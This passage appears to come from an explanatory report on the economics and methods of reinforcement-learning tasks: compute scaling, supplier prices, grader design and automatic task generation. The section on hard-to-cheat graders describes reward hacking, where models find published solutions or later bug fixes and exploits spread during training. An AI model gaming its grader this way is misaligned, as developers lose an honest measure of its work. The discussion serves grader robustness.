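Reusing a problem doesn't change this ratio. Training on it 25 times with 16 rollouts each time gives 400 grades, and so at most 400 bits, from about four million generated tokens. Pre-training on four million tokens would provide about 12 million bits. A developer with few tasks can therefore use a lot of compute on them before exhausting them.

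Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is far more useful than the rest. It is nearly always useful to know whether a program works, while the exact wording of a hasty website comment hardly matters. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit per rollout. The million-to-one ratio gives good reason to expect RLVR to need a lot of compute, but it doesn't measure how much less a model improves.

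Ord's second analysis, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, measures improvement using the slopes of OpenAI's published graphs for o1 and o3. Raising a score on AIME from about 20% to 80% took either roughly 100 times as much compute per answer or roughly 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute, would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

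The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because this stage was so small. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, the total rises by less than 10%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. In November 2025 Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which scaling reinforcement learning would require much more compute. Further gains would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

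The figure of a million is much less certain than the slopes. It relies on older estimates that using 100 times more training compute has the same effect as using about 1,000 times more compute per answer. If the effect matched only 100 times more compute per answer, the same method would give 10,000 instead of a million. The slopes come from a few graphs by one company, mostly for one maths competition.

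Low information per token also can't by itself explain why returns diminish so fast. If RLVR always provided a fixed fraction of the information that pre-training does, it would need more compute to reach any given score, but each tenfold increase would bring the same gain. Longer rollouts are a better explanation. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps n, total compute grows as n², so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A developer could reduce this effect by limiting answer length, although Khatri and colleagues found that longer answers raise the ceiling.

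The returns may also have been poor partly because compute grew much faster than the supply of tasks. While reinforcement learning was cheap, developers had little reason to spend heavily on new tasks, and repeated passes over the same ones bring diminishing gains. As compute becomes more expensive, new tasks become a better use of each additional dollar, and the returns from spending on both together could improve. This is plausible, but OpenAI's graphs can't confirm it because they don't show how many tasks the company used.

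Training can also help a model use longer reasoning, so the two are not simply substitutes. Ord himself estimates that reinforcement learning enabled one Anthropic model to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. A model without that training might gain little from the extra tokens.

Models released since Ord's analysis have kept improving quickly, to the point of saturating Tier 4 of FrontierMath, and GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench Science. These results are evidence against any claim that reasoning models had nearly stopped improving in late 2025. They are weaker evidence against Ord's own view, because he allowed for another jump or two and for continued gains from longer reasoning. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than from pre-training, better methods or compute per answer.

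He also predicted that reinforcement learning would make progress narrower, with large gains in the subjects developers train on and fewer surprises elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's results are consistent with this, since it nearly finished Tier 4 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the much broader Humanity's Last Exam. But a single comparison between two companies' models is weak evidence, and a good test would require knowing which subjects each company had trained on.

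## 2025 to 2026: the price and quality of tasks built by people

As reinforcement learning takes up more compute, poor tasks waste more money, and developers have begun to buy better ones from specialised suppliers. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 new companies selling environments in January 2026. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, which hire professionals to write and check training data, also sell environments, and developers have their own teams building them. These suppliers' experience provides evidence about two premises of the no-limit argument: that developers can produce tasks at will, and that graders can check the results cheaply and correctly.

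### Building the environment

硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese data industry, describes a hard office task. A manager asks the model to arrange a trip to Shanghai next week to see someone. The model has to search his chats, emails and calendar to find out who he means and when they can meet, and then plan the trip.

To turn this into a training task, the supplier builds a small fictional company with a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system. Sending an email has to change the mailbox. Everything must return to its starting state before the next rollout, and simultaneous rollouts must not mix up their data. Many suppliers still deliver a static, step-by-step recording of a person working through the task once. If the model takes a different route, the recording doesn't cover what happens next.

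The fictional company also needs years of believable correspondence. Some suppliers buy the records of bankrupt companies, and one of them, Humanlaya, looks for companies that had about 100 employees at their peak. For legal tasks, Mercor asks lawyers from large firms to outline a case they worked on and the emails and files it involved. Models then help write the documents, as Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explains in Sequoia Capital's mid-2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

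SemiAnalysis reports that copies of ordinary websites cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One person told Barber and Denain that a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Each copy can support hundreds of tasks. Over 300 tasks, a website copy adds about $67 to the cost of each task, and the Slack copy adds $1,000. But the cheaper copies are often poor value. A researcher at one AI developer complained that most people use AI to quickly generate buggy websites that are useless for training.

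### Writing a grader that is hard to cheat

In the Shanghai task, checking that the model sent an email isn't enough, because the model may have written to the wrong person or forgotten an attachment. The quality of the itinerary also depends on what the two people prefer. Experts therefore break the request down into a rubric, and 硅星人Pro reports that some tasks need 40 or 50 conditions, or even more than 100. Other office work is easier to grade. In an example from Turing's *Agentic Environments*, the model picks promising sales prospects and enters a deal for each one in a customer database, converting prices from rupees to dollars. A program can compare those entries with the correct ones.

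Mechanize, a San Francisco company that builds software engineering tasks, grades work using both automatic tests and a judging model that follows a rubric. Tests are reliable, but the task instructions must specify exactly what the tests check. A judging model allows more freedom but may grade the same work differently from one time to the next.

Some graders are too strict. In one of Mechanize's examples, the grader checked for a parameter name that the model had no way to determine. In another, the model was instructed to push its work to the main branch. It pushed to the main branch of a copy of the repository it had made, but the grader checked only the original, so the model scored zero.

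A grader that is too lenient invites reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. A model might find a published solution on the web, or find the bug already fixed in a later version of the code repository. One founder said making a grader robust takes many rounds of checking. Preventing reward hacking was still a top priority in early 2026, even though models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year.

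Rare exploits are especially hard to find. Mercor checks a grader by scoring ten rollouts and having software and people review the scores. Suppose the model cheats successfully in 1% of rollouts. Ten rollouts will contain no successful cheating about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). In training, a group of 64 rollouts will contain at least one case about 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴), and five such groups will contain at least one about 96% of the time. If the model solves the task honestly in 2% of rollouts, a third of all rewards go to cheating from the start, and training then makes the exploit more common.

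Reviewing more rollouts would catch more of these faults, but long rollouts are slow to run and read. A typical task takes one engineer at Mechanize about a week to build, and most of the effort goes into repairing the grader. Reward hacking therefore limits the supply of tasks even when there are plenty of ideas for them.

### Calibrating difficulty and retiring tasks

Before selling a task, the supplier runs current models on it many times. If every run fails, a second expert attempts the task without seeing the solution, to check that it is possible. The trade calls this a blind solve. In the Shanghai task, a blind solve might show that nothing in the mailbox identifies the person the manager wants to see.

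Foody likes tasks that a model fails on a single attempt but solves once or twice in 16, a pass rate above the usual minimum of 2 or 3%. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because tasks at 0% can become learnable after the model has trained on the others.

Mechanize also expects its engineers to explain why models fail, based on many attempts. Good reasons include that the model ignored the conventions of the existing code or made a decision it should have discussed with a colleague. New engineers' most common mistake is underestimating the models, so the company advises them to make their first idea ten times harder.

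Even experts misjudge which problems models can solve. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge AI that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. He then watches the latest version of ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. Writers sometimes go unpaid for such problems. circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, describes a platform that paid a maths student nothing for questions the model solved quickly.

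When one developer retires a task, suppliers can still sell it to developers with weaker models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, points out that a product loses value as models improve, which gives suppliers a reason to sell it widely and soon. Environments last longer than tasks. For example, developers buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models.

### What tasks cost

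Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, but Barber and Denain heard of rare, especially complex programming tasks that cost $20,000. In mid-2026 Foody gave a range of $50 to $10,000, with $2,000 as an example for a law task. The price depends largely on the cost of labour. For example, Mercor pays $1,500 for ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, then adds a margin.

Software tasks can cost much more to make. Mechanize offers engineers salaries of $300,000 to $400,000, so at 50 working weeks a year, a task that takes an engineer one week costs $6,000 to $8,000 in salary alone. Either Mechanize charges far more than the usual price, or it sells the same task several times.

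An exclusive task costs four or five times as much as one the supplier may also sell to others. If the ordinary price is $1,000, a developer pays $4,000 to $5,000 to keep competitors from training on the same task. Prices in China seem to be similar. 硅星人Pro reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $450) for a record of a user's actions in an application and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a record of a complete piece of work, though these prices may not include a grader.

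### Mechanize's argument that cheap tasks waste compute

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, August 2025) argues that developers should spend much more on each task. The three wrote it on behalf of Mechanize, which sells environments to AI developers and so profits if buyers believe the argument.

They started from the price of Grok 4, xAI's model, which was $15 per million output tokens. The tasks they worked with already took about 100,000 tokens per rollout, and they expected this to grow fivefold within a year. With 64 rollouts per task, one training run would then cost

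500,000 × $15/1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task.

A developer uses a task in several research and production runs, and the compute for five uses costs $2,400. Erdil and colleagues concluded that saving money on the task itself therefore makes little sense.

The logic is easiest to see with a fixed budget. If compute costs $2,400 per task, a developer with $1 billion can buy and train on 400,000 tasks at $100 each, or about 227,000 at $2,000 each. Paying 20 times as much per task reduces the number of tasks by only 43%. The expensive tasks are the better choice if each one improves the model at least

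(2,400 + 2,000) / (2,400 + 100) = 1.76

times as much as a cheap one. If compute costs only $600 per task, the expensive one has to be 3.7 times as good.

The compute estimate therefore matters, and $2,400 is probably too high for most tasks. Erdil and colleagues say they took their figure of 64 rollouts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek used 16 per question for R1-Zero. DeepSeekMath used 64. With 16 rollouts, the cost falls to $120 per run, or $600 over five runs.

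Grok 4's price may also overstate the cost to xAI. The price equals what xAI gives up by training only if customers would have bought all that computing at full price. Redwood Research suggested that API prices, which developers charge for access to a model through software, could easily be three times what the compute costs them. It estimated the total compute for a hard programming task at $10 to $1,000. However, the $480 covers the rollouts but not the updates to the model's weights. ChinaTalk cites a study in which rollouts took more than 70% of the time in this kind of training, so the updates might increase the cost by up to about 40%.

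Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of compute, or $278 per task, which falls between these estimates. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, according to Sequoia Capital. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, seven times as much as the compute. A company planning to train only once might reasonably have preferred cheaper tasks, but a developer that reuses tasks or a supplier that resells them can spread the cost.

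Erdil and colleagues' argument also depends on expensive tasks being much better than cheap ones, which their calculation doesn't show. A developer can avoid some of the waste by testing cheap tasks before a large run and discarding those that the model always or never solves. At $7.50 per rollout, 16 trial rollouts cost $120. But this test doesn't reveal whether a grader rewards the wrong work, so careful checking is still useful.

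Mechanize predicted that within about a year, developers would favour quality over quantity and would probably soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models. This was partly right. By mid-2026, Mercor was charging $2,000 for complex legal tasks and up to $10,000 for others. But typical prices in early 2026 were still $200 to $2,000, and Foody's range started at $50. Developers also still wanted quantity, as Foody said some might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. Redwood Research had expected the average environment to cost at most a tenth of Mechanize's forecast. That now looks too low for tasks built by people, though it may be right for an average that includes the cheap tasks developers generate automatically.

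### The size of the market

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The table shows how many tasks that sum would buy and what training on all of them would cost at Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task.

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute to train on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | 5,000,000 | $12 billion |
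| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $120 million |

Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2026. A billion dollars, about 5% of that, would buy five million tasks at $200 each. Training on five million long tasks would take about $12 billion of compute, nearly two thirds of the projected spending, so OpenAI would run short of compute well before it ran short of money for $200 tasks. The $12 billion is an overestimate because cheap tasks are usually shorter. Even 500,000 tasks would be about six times the number of automatically graded questions in DeepSeek-R1's training.

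Enough people appear to be available to write half a million tasks. At ten hours each, the tasks would take five million hours, twice the 2.5 million hours that Mercor's experts worked in the second quarter of 2026. Making 50,000 tasks by Mechanize's method would take about 1,000 engineers a year, but the company has around 35 employees.

Most sales figures cover training data of all kinds. 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, with 91% of it from developers of general-purpose models. Foody's figure of 50,000 tasks a month is hard to reconcile with this. At $2,000 each, one customer ordering that many tasks would pay $100 million a month, about the same as Mercor's average monthly revenue from all its customers in that period. Orders of this size must have been recent or rare, or the tasks must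 have cost much less.

Environments are probably a growing part of the total. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, Scale AI's head of product for agents and environments, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures cover only one supplier, which several large developers had mostly stopped using after Meta invested in it.

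Chinese developers buy from the same companies. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* reports that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data suppliers, citing industry sources who spoke to Forbes. Only part of this pays for environments, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* found no separate estimate of that spending. ChinaTalk reports that some Chinese laboratories buy exactly the products that Anthropic and OpenAI use, because they know these work. Each task can then train more models without anyone writing a new one.

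This trade may grow, as Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two competing data companies criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese clients, and that its chief executive rejected the charge that it was helping those clients copy American models.

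### Quality at scale, and the trend in progress

The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. One founder said the hard part is managing experts and checking their work, not finding them. For example, contractors may use a language model to do the job, and a supplier that hires quickly needs more supervisors to catch this. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a project in which the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task while the workforce tripled. Workers who exceeded the limit were not paid for the task.

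硅星人Pro reports that Chinese developers now measure the return on the data they buy by comparing training with and without it, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. This should improve quality over time, but it also means that some of the data they bought earlier was of little use.

Redwood Research argued in 2025 that better environments for reinforcement learning should keep AI progress on its existing trend rather than lift it above. It expected them to be an important source of progress over the next year or two, but thought they had already been one in late 2024 and 2025. In its view, the trend consists of many such improvements, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and progress would have slowed without them. Redwood was responding to the argument that developers have increased the compute for reinforcement learning but mostly used it on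 bad environments, so better ones might produce a sudden jump in what models can do.

One objection is that developers have only recently begun to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit is still to come. Scale's rapid shift towards reinforcement learning is some evidence for this. Redwood answered that the people and money for environments come from other work that was nearly as productive, so the net gain is smaller than it looks. Progress would rise above the trend only if environments were far better than the alternatives and developers had so far missed most of the benefit. Redwood considered this possible but saw little public evidence for it.

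Mercor's result in corporate law shows that a fairly small set of good tasks can greatly improve a model in one field, but a developer may need a similar set for each of hundreds of other fields just to maintain its usual pace. Mercor also reported gains on professional tests outside the training set, which would reduce the number of sets required. Rane was more cautious and told Kantrowitz that there is some generalisation but with fundamental limitations.

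Redwood's argument is about the speed of progress, so it is compatible with the suppliers' claims about quality. If both are right, developers need a steady supply of better tasks from suppliers just to keep improving at the same rate.

### Scarcity or ambition

It isn't clear whether the price of a comparable task has risen. Foody's mid-2026 range was wider at both ends than the one Barber and Denain reported a few months earlier, and neither range is an average. Some buyers are trying to push prices down. SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies partly to make them compete. Total spending has clearly grown, and suppliers now offer much longer and more complicated tasks.

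Average pay for experts seems close to its 2023 level, whereas a growing shortage should make it rise quickly. Mercor pays an average of $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS, and GPQA's question writers earned almost $100 an hour in 2023, though the comparison is rough because the mix of professions differs. Some specialists can get far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* lists advertised rates of up to $400 for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. Pay also varies widely for similar work. In law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found rates in early December 2026 from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

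Foody nevertheless says that demand is three to four times what Mercor can supply. He has a reason to say so while his company is raising money, but a shortage is plausible among people who combine deep expertise with a good sense of what models can't yet do. Mercor says it accepts only 1 or 2% of applicants, so many people want the work but it considers few of them suitable.

The evidence therefore suggests that tasks are expensive mainly because developers are more ambitious, and partly because the right experts, and supervisors who can maintain quality, are somewhat scarce. Hourly pay has been fairly stable, so a task costs more mainly because it takes more hours. Developers choose harder tasks partly out of ambition and partly because their models have little left to learn from easier ones. The cost of a task that is still informative can therefore rise even if experts' hourly pay stays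 the same.

Foody expects the next tasks to take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour, a single blind solve costs $15,000 for a 100-hour task and $150,000 for a 1,000-hour task. A billion dollars would pay for about 6,700 blind solves of 1,000-hour tasks, not counting the environment, the grader or the checks against cheating.

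## 2025 to 2026: tasks made by machines

One check of a long task can cost $15,000, so developers have a strong reason to let machines write the tasks. Machines can easily produce tasks in bulk, as the addition problems showed, but a useful generator must also supply a correct grader with each task and keep finding things the current model hasn't learned. The methods researchers tried in 2025 and 2026 all get some of what these two jobs require from outside the model being trained, whether from human problems, a stronger model or software that can check answers. The best models have no stronger model to learn from, so they can't use methods that depend on one.

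### Models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model write programming puzzles and then solve them. Each puzzle consists of a short program, an input and the program's output. As the proposer, the model writes the program and the input, and a Python interpreter runs the program on that input to get the output. As the solver, the model works out a missing part from the others.

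Suppose the program reverses a list and then drops the first item. Given the input [1, 2, 3], the solver has to predict [2, 1]. In another version, the solver gets the program and the output [2, 1] and has to find an input that produces it. Many inputs would work, so the interpreter runs the program on the solver's answer and checks that the output is [2, 1]. In the last version, the solver gets a few inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program.

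The interpreter also screens the puzzles, rejecting programs that crash, use risky software packages or give different results when run twice. The process started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. Each prompt to the proposer included a few earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different.

The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. If the solver succeeds in a share r of its n attempts, the proposer earns

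1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1.

For a puzzle with a true pass rate of p, the expected reward is therefore (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n. With eight attempts, it peaks at a pass rate of about 26%. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder puzzles to keep earning the same reward, which partly recreates the improving opponent that AlphaZero had in Go.

This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size in the comparison scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-collected problems, but it started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B. Self-play from that version reached only about 46.8, based on the gains Zhao and colleagues report. Self-play added 3.2 points to Llama-3.1-8B's score, compared with 4.5 from training on human maths problems. Self-play therefore came close to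 matching training on human problems without using any.

The coding model's maths scores also rose by 15.2 points, although every puzzle was about code. Models that other researchers had trained on human coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths.

Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tests resembling the puzzles, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving. Self-play can therefore stall even though the proposer can keep writing puzzles. The runs were too short to show where the larger models would level off.

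*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses the same arrangement for questions that require a search. The proposer and the solver start as copies of one model. The proposer writes questions that take different numbers of steps to answer, and receives less reward for simple ones as the solver improves. Nobody has to write questions or answers, but the facts come from a search environment instead of an interpreter, so the model can learn to find only what the searchable documents contain.

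### A grader that can't be wrong

A proof checker can confirm a claim about infinitely many cases, whereas an interpreter checks what a program does with a particular input. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaProof with Lean, a formal language whose software verifies every step of a proof.

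Problems for Lean must be written in its own language, and people have written relatively few. DeepMind therefore had a version of its Gemini model translate about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements.

A mistranslated problem can still be a useful training task. If the original asks for a proof that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, and the translation leaves out "greater than 2", the statement becomes false, but AlphaProof can still earn its reward by disproving it with 2 as the counterexample. DeepMind randomly told the system to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean checked the result either way. A similar mistake in an ordinary answer key would have led to rewards for wrong answers.

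AlphaProof still learned a great deal from people. Its three-billion-parameter network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then imitated about 300,000 steps from human proofs. The reinforcement learning that followed took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). By the end, the system had proved or disproved all but a fraction of the 80 million statements, so even a set this large gradually loses its value for training. The set also had about 80 statements for each original problem, so the number of distinct ideas was probably much closer to one million.

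When AlphaProof couldn't solve a problem, it could generate variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and train on those before returning to the original. On two collections of competition problems, this solved another 15% of the problems after a 12-hour search on one TPU, though it could take hundreds of TPU-days per problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2, it reached a silver medallist's score after several days of computation.

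These results are the best evidence that a system can make useful tasks for itself at the edge of its ability. They depend on a checker that accepts only valid proofs, and few subjects outside mathematics have a comparable checker.

### Questions made from ordinary text

Most writing comes with no proof to check or program to run, but Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) turned some of it into gradable tasks in *Golden Goose*. They had GPT-5 remove several consecutive reasoning steps from a passage and write plausible but wrong alternatives. The model in training has to choose the option that fills the gap, and the grader only compares its choice with the removed text. For example, one passage explains why a copper sulphate solution turns dark blue when ammonia is added, and the model has to pick the missing chemical equation.

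In this way they produced more than 700,000 tasks from university textbooks, a competition maths forum and programming problems without tests. The forum includes many proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training because they are hard to grade.

The method was a response to a measured shortage of useful tasks. The ProRL training set has 136,000 tasks, but after long training on it, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a mix of successes and failures on only about a quarter of them. Stronger models seem to use up a fixed set sooner. Qwen3-4B-Instruct stopped improving on the same set after about 300 steps, whereas an earlier, weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters had kept improving for more than 2,000.

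About 70% of the new tasks gave mixed results, but this figure is less impressive than it looks. With nine options and 16 rollouts, a model that guesses at random gets at least one right answer and one wrong answer about

1 − (8/9)¹⁶ ≈ 85%

of the time. A mixed group is therefore weak evidence that a multiple-choice task teaches anything.

The training results are better evidence. After Qwen3-4B-Instruct had stopped improving, adding the new tasks raised its average over 15 benchmarks by 2.3 points, while continuing with the old tasks alone lowered it by 0.8. For the smaller model, the difference was largest in science, where it gained 3.5 points with the new tasks and 0.1 with the old ones alone. Lu and colleagues also made 180,000 cybersecurity tasks from web pages, and 100 steps of training on them added 4.4 points on three cybersecurity tests.

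However, GPT-5 wrote the questions, and the models trained on them were far weaker. The paper's title calls the supply of tasks "unlimited", but the method only gets more out of the same finite stock of human text that pre-training uses.

### Combining and building environments

Developers can also make new tasks by combining existing ones. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 300 small environments. Each has a program that generates inputs, a function that computes the correct output, a description for the model and a checker. Software can connect two environments if one outputs the type of data that the other takes as input.

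For instance, one environment might count the vowels in a sentence and another might list the prime factors of a number. Joined together, they make a new task, which is to find the prime factors of the number of vowels. The software gets the right answer by running the two functions in order, so nobody has to write a new grader. If any environment could follow any other, 300 of them would form 27 million chains of three. The actual number is smaller because many environments don't fit together and the software discards chains that crash or take too long.

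The same chain can become several kinds of problem. In one, the model must give every intermediate result and receives a reward of K/t for getting the first K of t steps right. In another, it is given the starting value, the final value and the steps in shuffled order, and must restore the order. A harder version adds steps that don't belong. The researchers also put several unrelated problems into one prompt and reward the model for the share it solves.

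With the same number of problems, training on combinations of environments raised benchmark scores more than training on single environments. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 48.2 to 48.8 with single environments and to 51.3 with combinations. Qwen3-14B rose from 58.8 to 60.1 with single environments and to 61.1 with combinations. None of the benchmarks were used to build the environments, and some tested quite different skills, such as following instructions. In a further experiment, training on combinations of 50 environments worked about as well as training on 300 separate ones.

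Lengthening the chain can also make a task with easy steps difficult again. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 12-step chain correctly about 89% of the time, and a 69-step chain about half the time. Longer chains therefore keep the tasks informative, though the model increasingly practises avoiding slips rather than new skills.

These environments are much simpler than the fictional companies and copied websites that suppliers sell. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build environments closer to those automatically. One AI agent searches the web for documentation of real tools and proposes an environment, such as a travel service. A second agent writes the database and the code. A third tests whether the tools work and the database changes correctly, and sends back error reports until the tests pass. The agents produced 85 environments with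 842 tools.

To create tasks, software maps which tools need the results of others. For example, booking a hotel requires an ID number that the agent gets by listing the hotels. The software picks a chain of these tools, and a language model fills the database and writes a request that the chain would satisfy. The model then rewrites the request to sound more like a person, leaving out details that the agent can work out. Agents attempt the task several times, and the best attempt becomes the reference for grading. The reward combines how closely an agent's actions match the reference with whether the database ends in the right state, minus a penalty for unnecessary steps.

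Xu and colleagues used 1,622 conversations as demonstrations and 953 for reinforcement learning to train three small Qwen3 models. The average score of the 4-billion-parameter version rose from 24.1 to 27.3 with the demonstrations and to 30.8 with reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter version's pass rate on a test with real tools rose from 5.2% to 13.8%, but its score on telecom support tasks fell from 21.9% to 13.2%.

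Going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, which the researchers report as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the second would be expected to help less even if each new environment were equally useful. A more serious limit is that the reference used for grading comes from agents that have already done the task, so there is nothing reliable to grade against when the agents can't do it.

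### Adjusting the difficulty during training

A task generator with adjustable settings can make harder tasks as a model improves. In the arithmetic game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A generator might use four numbers up to 10 at one setting and six numbers up to 100 at another. Ranking all the possible settings by difficulty in advance is hard, because the settings interact and difficulty depends on the model.

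Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, use training results to choose the settings. They score each problem by the share of rollouts that failed, or zero if every rollout failed. They call this score regret, and it is the same as the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero. It needs no extra computation because training already produces the rollouts.

Training starts with a list of settings spread across the whole range. At each step, the software mostly picks settings with high regret, and gives some priority to those it hasn't used for a while. It sometimes changes one value of a chosen setting slightly, or replaces the setting with a random one. It then generates new problems, trains the model on them and updates the list. When the list is full, each new setting replaces the one with the lowest priority.

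The largest difference was on a task about dice probabilities. A model with four billion parameters, trained for 500 steps, reached 71.8% accuracy with this method and solved 20.7% of the hardest problems. The best alternative reached 33.3% accuracy and stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps. Most of the advantage depended on small changes to the settings, without which accuracy was only 33.5%. In 200-step runs on a box-pushing puzzle, decimal arithmetic and Countdown, the method beat the next-best one by about four to six points.

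This is good evidence that a fixed range of difficulty can stop progress when a wider range would allow more. But Faro and colleagues tested each model on the same kind of puzzle it had trained on, and a model that can handle more dice may not have learned anything useful for other work. The method also requires a generator with suitable settings, and nobody has one for legal advice or experimental biology.

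### A pool of 78,000 problems

In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied how to make new problems from the ones a model can't solve. They first measured how much a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, could still learn from existing problems. They pooled about 78,000 maths problems from widely used training sets and ran the model eight times on each, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt.

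| Result in eight attempts | Share of problems | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always solved | 81.5% | 63,600 |
| Sometimes solved | 12.2% | 9,500 |
| Never solved | 6.3% | 4,900 |

Only the 12.2% would have produced a training signal, and that share depends on the token limit as well as the number of attempts. Among the harder problems in the pool, the share that gpt-oss-120b never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6% when the limit rose from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, because many of the problems it had failed needed more than 16,000 tokens.

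Having more problems did not guarantee better results. In a small comparison, training on 862 informative problems worked better than training on the full set of 6,922 from which researchers had selected them. But this selection discards the problems the model never solves, which show what it can't do.

Lu and colleagues tested whether such problems could still be useful, using 98 that gpt-oss-120b had failed on every attempt. For each, they wrote an easier problem that needed some of the same reasoning and put its solution in the prompt. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%. It evidently understood the problems at least in part but was missing particular steps.

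### Why asking for variants didn't help

The obvious way to exploit this is to show a strong model a hard problem with its solution and ask for similar ones. Lu and colleagues tried this and kept only variants that gpt-oss-120b sometimes solved. Training the model on 2,195 original problems gave an average score of 65.3 on four sets of competition problems. Training it on about as many variants gave 63.9, and training it on about as many problems made by their own method gave 69.2.

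The variants did no better than the originals because most were too similar to them. A much easier example than the problems in the experiment is to count the divisors of 12! (the product of the numbers from 1 to 12) that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. A solver splits 12! into its prime factors and counts the combinations that leave the right remainder, which gives 66. Replacing 12! with 13! changes the answer but not the method, so a model that can solve one has little to learn from the other.

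In a blind comparison, GPT-5.6 rated each generated problem from 1 to 5 on how well it preserved the original reasoning and on how novel it was. Only 3.0% of the direct variants scored at least 4 on both, compared with 19.7% of the problems from the new method. These ratings agree with the training results, though one model's ratings are not strong evidence.

Asking for more variants didn't solve this. For 64 problems, the researchers kept requesting variants until they had used slightly more tokens than their own method needed. This produced at least one variant of suitable difficulty for 56 problems, compared with 48 for their method. But only 13 problems had a variant that was also new and preserved the reasoning, compared with 28 for their method.

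### Taking problems apart and rebuilding them

MagicBeanStalk gets more variety by changing the parts of a problem before putting them back together. It uses five strong models as teachers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and several weaker models as students.

1. The teachers attempt a problem whose answer is known. The method keeps the first solution that reaches this answer, and drops the problem if no teacher succeeds.
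2. A teacher splits the problem into two or three easier ones that practise the skills it requires, each with its own solution.
3. A student that fails the original problem gets the easier ones as worked examples and tries again. If no student improves, the teacher has to find another way to split the problem. If the split does help, the teacher splits the easier problems in the same way, down to three levels.
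4. At the lowest level, a teacher writes harder versions of the small problems. The method discards any that the weakest student solves more than 80% of the time.
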